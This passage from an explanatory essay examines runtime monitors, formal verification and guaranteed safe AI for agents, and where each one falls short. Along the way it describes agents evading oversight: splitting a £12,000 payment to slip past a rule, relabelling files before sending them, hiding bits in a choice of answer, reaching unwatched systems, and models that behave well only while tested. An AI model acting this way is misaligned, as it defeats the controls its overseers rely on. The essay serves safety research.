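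When data is copied from one file to another, its label goes with it. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive company inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, even though the commands are identical, because the report has inherited the inventory's label.

An email agent could also read a confidential file and summarise it in the body of a message. Tether covers the equivalent case by labelling the agent's working memory as sensitive once the agent has read a sensitive file. The same rule would stop an email agent from writing to anyone outside for the rest of the session, even about something unrelated to the file, which is safe but would infuriate many users.

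Sistla and colleagues proved general properties of their policy engine, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal. Users can also prove that a policy maintains a chosen property over runs of any length. The component that infers what a command did has no such proof, so Sistla and colleagues tested it on large numbers of automatically generated file operations. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes systems it can't trace and attacks that are harmful only because of what the content means.

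### When a classifier supplies the label

Many organisations haven't labelled their files, so a classifier might have to decide which ones are confidential. Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 emails, each with a 1% chance of being an attempted violation, and the classifier misses 2% of violations. If all these events are independent, the chance that any particular email is an undetected violation is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Therefore:

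- expected number of undetected violations = 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2
- chance of at least one = 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The proof is still valid, as it was for the aircraft that landed in the occupied field. To reduce the chance of any leak to 1%, the classifier could miss only about one in 10,000 attempted violations. A stricter classifier would probably also block more legitimate emails. Even a 1% false alarm rate would block about 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

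The calculation is too optimistic when there is an adversary. The 2% figure is an average over the classifier's test documents, but an attacker can search for a wording that the classifier misses and reuse it. The errors are then no longer independent, and the miss rate for later attempts may be close to 100%. Recorded labels can also be wrong, because people forget to mark files, but an attacker can't change a recorded label by rewording an email.

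An agent that keeps retrying causes a similar problem without an attacker. If it rewords a blocked email ten times and each version has an independent 2% chance of getting through, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. When LeanGuard gave no reasons for its refusals, one small model did keep retrying, making 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions.

### What the guarantee depends on

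Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor. If the email agent can also create public links to files or run its own programs, a perfect check on emails does not cover those actions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents under test had reached outside systems, so developers cannot safely assume that an agent will use only the routes they are watching.

The model must also be unable to change the monitor, the rules or the records behind the labels. *Agenra* (2026), which presents another wrapper with a verified core in Lean, assumes this protection rather than proving it. An email agent with permission to edit file attributes could mark a file as public and then send it without breaking the rule. Attackers can also corrupt the records. In *Agenra*'s example, a compromised directory supplies the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule.

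Finally, a verified component can prevent a harm only if its rules cover it. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents had broken the customer service policy as written in English. LeanGuard had blocked every call that the formal policy forbade, but the judge still flagged 6.5% of the runs in which LeanGuard explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. Some of these verdicts were mistakes, while others concerned requirements missing from the formal policy.

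Automatic translation won't reliably fill such gaps. In one benchmark that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations were well formed, but only about 25% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to check the meaning of each rule.

### Which ethical requirements fit

A wrapper is well suited to enforcing rules about permissions, data flow and irreversible actions. An agent usually has to make a tool call to spend money, disclose a file or delete a database, and software often already records the facts needed to check a rule. A developer can require a person's approval for every tool that isn't on a list of reversible ones. If the developer forgets to list a reversible tool, the only result is an unnecessary approval request.

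When the harm comes from what the model tells someone, there may be no tool call to block. Sankar and colleagues found that such attacks still succeeded in 30% of guarded customer service and travel runs, compared with 41% of unguarded ones. Some medical attacks, such as those that made an agent ignore a patient's allergies, also still worked because the answer itself could cause harm.

A few narrow honesty requirements can be enforced by checking records. For example, a company could let its agent announce a refund only through a template that the payment system fills in. But a rule like this can't stop an agent from listing a product's benefits and leaving out a serious defect, since every sentence may be true. To detect manipulation, the wrapper would need something to judge how a message is likely to influence a particular person. If a language model makes that judgement, its errors accumulate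 as they do with the confidential files, and people may disagree about which messages are manipulative.

Fairness in conversation is hard to monitor because, as with the loan decisions, unequal treatment shows up only when cases are compared. An assistant might give men more ambitious career advice than women with the same qualifications, and a monitor that sees one conversation at a time would miss it. The company could compare large numbers of conversations afterwards, but this would be a statistical audit, and by then people would already have acted on the advice.

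Wrappers are also better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. A monitor can stop a medical assistant from changing a prescription without approval, but it can't make the assistant notice that a patient needs an urgent warning. AgentSpec can carry out an action, much as the NAO robot could start a rescue, but in both cases a programmer had specified the trigger and the possible responses in advance.

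## Does guaranteed safe AI offer a workable version of the same idea?

The monitor on the email agent doesn't have to predict anything, because sending the confidential file is itself the violation. But a change to a power grid or a new DNA sequence may look harmless when an AI system proposes it and then injure people weeks later. To block such an action, a checker needs a model of its effects.

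Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs that rely on such a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined and named the family. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as specialists in formal verification. A British public agency now funds work based on the idea.

### A specification, a world model and a verifier

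The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The verifier tries to show that the system meets the specification in the world model. The strongest result is a proof that a violation can't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proven upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of that limit that gets more accurate with more computing time.

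The AI system can propose any action, but a gatekeeper lets the action through only if the verifier has shown that it meets the specification. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI instead restricted the channels through which it could act.

The formal definition uses a policy *π*, which is the system's rule for choosing actions, and three other parts:

- The world model *m* takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.
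- The specification *ψ* gives each policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The verifier *V* calculates *ψ*(*π*, *m*), or a range that contains it.

The system has its guarantee if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range, for example 0.999999 or above.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some of the probabilities are unknown, and human behaviour is the main difficulty. The model can allow a whole class of pedestrian movements instead of predicting what a pedestrian will do, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds for all of them. This avoids having to model a human mind, but it can make the system very cautious. For example, a car that has to be safe whatever pedestrians do might never start moving.

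Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0 to 5) | none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
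| Specification (0 to 7) | none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 4: logic, with neural networks supplying some of the labels | everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures; 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

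OpenAI's Model Spec fits level 2 of the specification scale, since the model itself interprets the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers at level 8 or above, where the developer at least knows how much the tests have left uncovered. The scales are useful because they show that a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a readable proof about a black-box simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. Level 4 of the specification scale also brings back the labelling step, because a neural network decides what counts as harm.

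### Why they want more than testing

Testers can find unsafe behaviour, but they can't show that none remains. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way of detecting. Or a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until deployment.

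Even without deception, testing gives weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a self-driving car completes a million miles without a serious failure. Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles in similar conditions. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so 95% confidence would require about three million failure-free miles. The estimate may also stop applying if other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

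Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for calculating risks from a theory instead of relying on trial and error, but a weaker one for proof, because engineers improved bridges with approximate calculations, safety margins and inspections, without proving that any particular bridge would stand. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such evidence, and see guaranteed safe AI as one part of a wider range of research.

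### The aircraft agent in the same terms

The unmanned aircraft of 2016 already had all three components, in simple forms.

| | Aircraft agent | Guaranteed safe AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | the agent must pick the most ethical available plan under a fixed ranking | typically, the probability of harm must stay below a limit |
| World model | a list of the principles each plan would violate | probabilities and equations for how people, machines and surroundings behave |
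| Verifier | a model checker that searches every combination of inputs | any method that produces a proof or a limit on the risk |
| Source of the proposed action | a stand-in for a planner, which returned a fixed list | any AI system, including one that nobody can interpret |

The agent does well on two of the three scales. It has a hand-written specification for a limited property (level 3) and a proof that failure is impossible relative to its world model (level 9). The world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but their definition of level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics. Nobody proved that about the aircraft's annotations, and a false annotation led the aircraft to land in the occupied field.

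Probabilities would help in that case. The original agent could only believe the field was empty or believe it wasn't. Suppose a newer world model gives a range for the chance that someone is there, and the specification limits the chance of hitting a person to 1%. The following figures are invented.

| Landing site | Chance that someone is there | Chance of hitting them if so | Highest chance of hitting someone |
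| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field | 1% to 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Road | 0.5% to 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |

The verifier has to use the top of each range, so the gatekeeper rejects the field and allows the road.

The world model can also include continuous motion. Suppose the aircraft touches down on the road at 30 metres per second and its brakes slow it by between 3 and 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration, so it lies between 90 and 150 metres. If the road is clear for 200 metres, the verifier can prove that the aircraft will stop in time, even though its exact stopping point is uncertain. The group's earlier checks included nothing like this.

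The biggest change in guaranteed safe AI is that an opaque system can submit an action together with a proof that the action is safe. Dennis and Fisher needed agents with readable rules because their model checker explored the agent's program itself. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it requires a huge search. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a checker for general mathematical proofs that takes only 300 lines of Python. People have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but they don't have to trust the AI system or understand how it found the action.

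However, a limit on risk doesn't help the aircraft choose when every option exceeds it. If the limit were 0.5%, the gatekeeper would reject both the field and the road while the fuel ran out. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic is unsafe, and require a trustworthy backup system. But the backup would still need a way to choose between bad options, which is what the ethical policy was for. Their self-driving example includes something similar to that policy, a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others.

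### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI that is at least as capable as people. In their plan, people keep control of the specifications. AI systems write programs and proofs that the programs meet the specifications, but they don't write the proof checker. Secure hardware runs only programs that have valid proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs to be mostly conventional code, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would convert those algorithms into code.

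Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorems. It implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, some situation consistent with the axioms makes the statement false. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

That works for a finite computer if the axioms describe it completely, because only one situation then fits them, but it doesn't work for a partial description. Suppose the axioms describe the email monitor but leave open whether the staff directory is accurate. There is then no proof that confidential files stay inside the organisation, because the axioms allow a directory with mistakes. But if the real directory is accurate, there may be no way to leak a file. A missing proof can therefore mean that the system is unsafe or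 that the description is incomplete, and any description of the physical world will be incomplete.

A proof can also fail to cover the weakness that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. Proving that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have made it any safer, because the code was so easy to guess.

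Their practical concern doesn't depend on the theorem. Capable attackers search for flaws, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the most serious threats involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures,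 perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

DNA is the main test case because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems would not synthesise biological designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a whole body, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and the simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body's starting state.

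Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can be correct without being precise, as with the range of stopping distances. For viruses, they suggest checking every protein the virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but rejecting too much is safe.

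This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body. It replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one, and supporters accept that their wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. But the check covers only infection of human cells. A sequence could instead code for a toxin or for a virus that destroys crops, so someone would have to think of every such harm and add a check for each.

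Caution also doesn't protect against a wrong assumption. If the road is icy and the aircraft's brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 450 metres to stop. The proof allows for a range of braking forces, but the real one is outside it.

Supporters also propose a simpler solution for DNA, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the gatekeeper stops the machine from making anything else. This could work, and the proof would involve no biology. However, most of Dickson's point would still stand, because the board would judge which sequences are safe and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing off the list. Any new sequence an AI system designs would have to wait for the board's approval, and new sequences are the reason to use AI for the job.

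Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This isn't convincing, because an AI system could find one harmful plan that works even if nobody can predict the effects of every plan. Its knowledge might also be in a network that nobody can interpret.

Some doubts about modelling are less serious. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate for the conditions AI systems operate in, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. That seems right, but the difficult step is getting from physics to models of cells and people, and better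 physics wouldn't make that much easier.

Dickson's objection is strongest for social harms. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, a world model would have to predict who will read it and what they will believe. For example, a genuine photograph can deceive people if someone posts it with the wrong date. Supporters largely agree with Dickson on this point. They say natural language is too open a domain for formal specifications of safety, so the approach isn't promising for chatbots. They think it suits problems that don't depend on what particular people decide to do. This is a major concession, because conversation is one of the main uses of frontier models.

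### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves that a system is safe in a world model must still show that the model matches the world. He says this moves the problem without solving it, and he would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He still supports verification as part of a wider portfolio, and he maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs against properties.

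A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much can depend on the world model. Suppose the verifier has proved that a system is safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. Then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If the proof instead allows a small risk *δ* within the model, simple addition gives a limit on the total:

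real risk ≤ *δ* + 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *δ* is 1 in a million, *ε* is 1 in 100,000 and *n* is 1,000, the total is about 1%, almost all of which comes from possible errors in the model. A better model would therefore reduce the total far more than a better proof would. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

For most physical systems, the value of *ε* would come from comparing predictions with observations, so the guarantee still depends on testing. An average error rate may be far too optimistic if the AI system searches through many plans for one that the gatekeeper will accept, because the search can find plans that the model gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern about specifications, that a rough measure of harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

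Research on learned world models supports Hatfield-Dodds here. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, report that current models generate realistic video but often break physical constraints and fail when someone intervenes in the scene. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way a system carries out its plans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends combining learned models with control theory or formal verification, which would help enforce known constraints but can't supply unknown ones.

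Supporters reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down, so outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over leaving assumptions implicit in training data, where nobody can question them in the same way. If the aircraft's designers had to state that its brakes slow it by at least 3 metres per second every second, an inspector could ask whether that holds on an icy runway.

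They also want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller if the two diverge. A guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful if something checks the assumption, as Bremner and colleagues recognised with their robot, so critics are unfair to say that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. But the warning has to come early enough, and on the icy road the monitor would detect the weak braking only after the aircraft had landed.

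One design tries to deal with this by verifying less. An untrusted AI system controls the machine as long as the verifier can show that, after the next few steps, a simple trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety. If the verifier can't show this, the trusted controller takes over immediately. Because the verifier has to predict only a short period, *n* stays small. The design suits machines that have a safe state to return to, but there is no such state once a virus has escaped or a message has persuaded someone to hand over their savings.

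Threat modelling is probably the better use of effort for harms like these, because a list of plausible dangers is useful even when nobody can calculate their effects. But it relies on people thinking of the right cases, and a verifier can find cases they miss. For example, the model checker showed that inconsistent comparisons could leave the NAO robot with no task to choose. In engineered systems with many interacting parts, developers have good reason to use both methods.

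Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models have far too many weights to verify. Supporters agree, but reply that the gatekeeper checks proposed actions, so it never has to verify the weights. That answers the objection as it applies to the gatekeeper, but it means giving up on proving anything about the model itself.

### Would everyone have to use it?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the plan to use AI mainly as a tool for writing verified software. He doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so a developer who insisted on it would fall behind competitors. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because someone can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

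Supporters reply that the loop is harmless if every important action has to pass through a gatekeeper. This is a good reply for a company that controls all of its agents' tools, but it's much weaker for the world as a whole, because an agent could act through any system that has no gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want global standards under which all sufficiently powerful hardware won't run unproved programs. Achieving this would take political as well as technical work, and it gets harder if small models that run on ordinary devices become capable of serious harm.

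### Where the design fits better

The objections about modelling are much less serious for software. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, so a world model can be nearly exact. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people have already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for AI safety work.

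A gatekeeper can have a verified core, as LeanGuard does. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes one with a proof that covers every possible input to its decision function. The function has only three inputs, two of which are yes-or-no values, and the proof applies to the code that actually runs. The proof shows, for example, that after the gate has shut, it refuses every request until a waiting period is over. It guarantees that the gate shuts when it should, but not that every action the gate lets through is harmless.

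*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that undecidability also rules out a perfect gatekeeper for arbitrary programs. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that rule-based safety faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No one knows a fast method that solves every problem of this kind. But engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs, and a proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check. Worst-case difficulty is therefore less of an obstacle if an AI system searches for the solution and a small program checks it.

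Software becomes much harder to verify when the harm occurs in someone else's system. Even if a developer proves that a program only sends well-formed queries to databases, a series of those queries could trigger an unknown bug in another company's server. To rule that out, the proof would have to include the code of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

An untrusted AI system could also hide information in its choice between correct answers. If 1,024 chip designs meet the specification, it can convey 10 bits by picking one of them, perhaps as a signal to another AI system. Supporters would require a proof that the answer is the only one possible. The system could then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This works for problems with a single solution, such as solving an equation that has only one. Most design problems have many solutions,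 and adding a requirement that only one design can meet, such as being the cheapest, can make the proof much harder to find.

For physical systems, supporters recommend the approach in settings where the science is well understood and chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Engineers have equations for the flow of power, and operators measure the state of the grid continuously. The original proposal was broader. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples included a medical adviser with a model of the human body and a system that designs verified interventions in the climate. Critics complain that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to argue that the work is important, but cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible.

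Supporters answer that many narrow systems could add up to broad protection, because secure water supplies, power stations and computers would limit what a hostile AI could do. That is a sensible aim, but it would protect the world from a frontier model, whereas alignment is meant to make the model itself behave well, including in conversations that no gatekeeper can judge.

### Agreed limits or ethics?

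The framework requires a specification but leaves its content open. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a high-level contract might encode "basic human values", but they don't explain how to write it. The top level of the specification scale covers everything people might want, and nobody has a method for reaching it. Supporters now say they want to specify which states, such as an overloaded power line, a system must avoid in a particular setting, rather than capture human preferences in full.

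The design therefore mainly enforces limits that people have already agreed on. It could also enforce an ethical ranking like the aircraft's if someone supplied one, but it doesn't help people decide what the ranking should be.

Even apparently technical limits involve ethical choices. Someone has to decide whether a 1% chance of hitting a person is acceptable, and whether stopping a virus justifies blocking useful gene therapies. A single limit can also fail to reflect who bears the risk. Suppose one aircraft makes all its emergency landings near the same village, and another spreads them evenly across a region. If each landing has the same chance of hurting someone, both aircraft meet the limit, but the villagers could reasonably object to the first.

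Dalrymple and colleagues expect explicit specifications to make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can inspect them. The smart home example shows the risk of relying on inspection alone. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose using AI tools to find surprising consequences of a draft specification for people to review. Dennis and Fisher's scenario checks serve the same purpose and would work equally well on a gatekeeper's rules.

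## Does the fall in the cost of proof make the approach practical?

A gatekeeper can approve an action only if someone can produce the proof, and until recently experts had to write most proofs about real software by hand. Language models now do much of that work, which makes verified software far more practical, including the software that surrounds a frontier model. The change helps much less with ethics, where writing the proof was seldom the hard part.

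### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

In October 2026 Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, a study it carried out with Theorem, a formal verification company. The study reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

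The property is simple. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory it may use) or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer put in the code). Each proof has roughly this form:

for every input *i* smaller than 64 MB, run(*i*) exits normally

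A fuzzer tests this statement one input at a time. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so the fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, describes how Anthropic and Theorem produced the proofs:

1. Claude turned an existing fuzz test into a formal specification.
2. It wrote a proof that the code meets the specification.
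3. Rocq, a separate proof checker, accepted or rejected the proof.
4. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof for the corrected version.

The finished proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library. The proofs are about the machine code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. Dennis and Fisher had a similar reason for checking an agent's program code instead of a separate model of it.

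Smith (2026) gives the number of lines of proof in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Keles (2026) links to the same study in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but mentions a billion lines. The two figures may count different things. Either amount is too much for anyone to read, but people don't have to read the proofs as long as Rocq works correctly.

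РБК-Украина reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. In one, a counter could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. A third let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. This is a different kind of mistake, because a program can ignore such a restriction without crashing.

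Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain bugs, since each proof covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. So far the method handles only single-threaded programs that include all their library code, are compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs don't carry over.

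That gap may close fairly soon. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two firms believe is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 program of a common type running under Linux. They produced it using frontier models with guidance from human experts. The restriction to one thread may matter more for AI safety, because a monitor that serves many agents at once would normally use several threads.

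The property is also weak. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so one could prove it safe in this sense.

### What proofs used to cost

The usual example of a large proof written by hand is seL4, the operating-system core that Tegmark and Omohundro mention. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an American defence programme, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for such proofs rose steeply with the size of the system, so few people attempted them.

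In the clearest comparison of costs, Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. The comparison may overstate the tool's advantage if the specialists had already worked out what to prove. Even so, the reduction from 15 person-months to half a day is very large.

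Language models suit this work because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* notes that an incorrect proof fails the check, so Claude could work with little supervision. Failed attempts waste only computing time. People can also cross-check the checker itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of the proof language Lean in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

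Organising the work was harder. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, then new, completed many complex steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. When Anthropic later had a group of agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that mapped which statements depended on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next.

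### What cheap proofs would have done for the robots

The unmanned aircraft of 2013 would have gained almost nothing, because its four checks took less than two minutes in all.

The NAO robot would have gained more. Its checker took days to cover three tasks, and the robot sometimes had five. A general argument can replace that search. Suppose the program goes down the list and always keeps the better of two tasks, and suppose the comparisons are consistent: if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. One can then prove that no task on the list beats the final choice, however long the list is:

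- After the first task, the claim is trivially true.
- Suppose it is true after *k* tasks, and the program looks at one more. If the new task doesn't beat the one it has kept, nothing changes.
- If the new task does beat it, the program keeps the new one. No earlier task can beat the new one, because by consistency that earlier task would also have beaten the old choice.

A current language model could probably write this proof in Lean within minutes, and someone could then extend it to the robot's actual code. The extended proof would cover five tasks or five hundred. It would still take as given the robot's predictions and the distance at which a person counts as safe, so it would remove a technical limit of the 2019 study but not the ethical ones.

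### ARIA's change of plan

The fall in the cost of proof also affected the largest public test of the gatekeeper idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. According to Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, the original thesis was that the programme would show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and that this would help persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

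In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that the programme would probably not have found a suitable applicant. ARIA said its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged".

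Ammann's revised thesis followed in May 2026.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | safe use of powerful AI through gatekeepers, with international agreement to require them | AI agents that produce verified software, hardware and models, to make society more resilient |
| Use of £18 million | adapting machine-learning models | tools for mathematical modelling and proof |
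| First applications | physical systems under software control | cybersecurity |

Ammann says the programme changed because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems, although existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could finish. ARIA says it meant this work to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It had assumed that developers might not release high-risk models openly, and it now considers that assumption false. If anyone can get a dangerous model without going through a gatekeeper, demonstrating that gatekeepers work will protect fewer people.

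ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because it expected other people's models to do the job, and it put the money into proof tools, so these changes should not be treated as a failure of formal verification. The statement about its conviction is also fair with regard to the value of mathematical guarantees. But the programme has given up the route it hoped would make gatekeepers a normal condition for deploying powerful AI. It will also provide less evidence about whether gatekeepers work for physical systems, which was the harder and more interesting question.

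Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because results come quickly. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

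Cheap proofs don't tell anyone what to prove. Suppose a company wants a manager to approve any large payment before its AI agent makes it. Someone writes the rule like this, where *r* is the recipient and *a* is the amount in pounds:

G(pay(*r*, *a*) ∧ *a* > 10,000 → Once approved(*r*, *a*))

Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000. A language model writes a monitor and a proof that no sequence of requests can break this rule, and the proof checker accepts the proof. The agent then tries to pay a supplier £12,000 without approval. The monitor blocks the payment, so the agent sends £6,000 twice. The proof is still correct because neither payment is above £10,000, but the supplier has received £12,000 without the manager's approval.

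The company can rewrite the rule, but each new version has a gap of its own.

| Rule | How £12,000 can still go out without approval |
| --- | --- |
| No single payment above £10,000 | two payments of £6,000 |
| No more than £10,000 a day to one recipient | £6,000 today and £6,000 tomorrow |
| No more than £10,000 in total to one recipient | £6,000 to each of two companies with the same owner |

The last rule would also delay routine small orders once a supplier had received £10,000 over several years. A language model could prove in an afternoon that a monitor enforces any of these rules, but it can't prove which rule the company meant.

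Dennis and Fisher's scenario checks would help here. If someone asks whether £12,000 can reach one supplier without approval, a checker will quickly find the two payments. But a person has to think of the question, or at least recognise the answer as a problem when an AI tool finds it.

Automating proofs may make such mistakes more common. Three specialists who spend five months on a proof have plenty of time to notice that the rule is odd, and they will probably ask why if the proof is suspiciously easy. When a model finishes the proof overnight, nobody has that opportunity. The danger grows if the model also writes the specification, because it could produce an empty requirement like Priya and Rao's first loan formula. Klein and June Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

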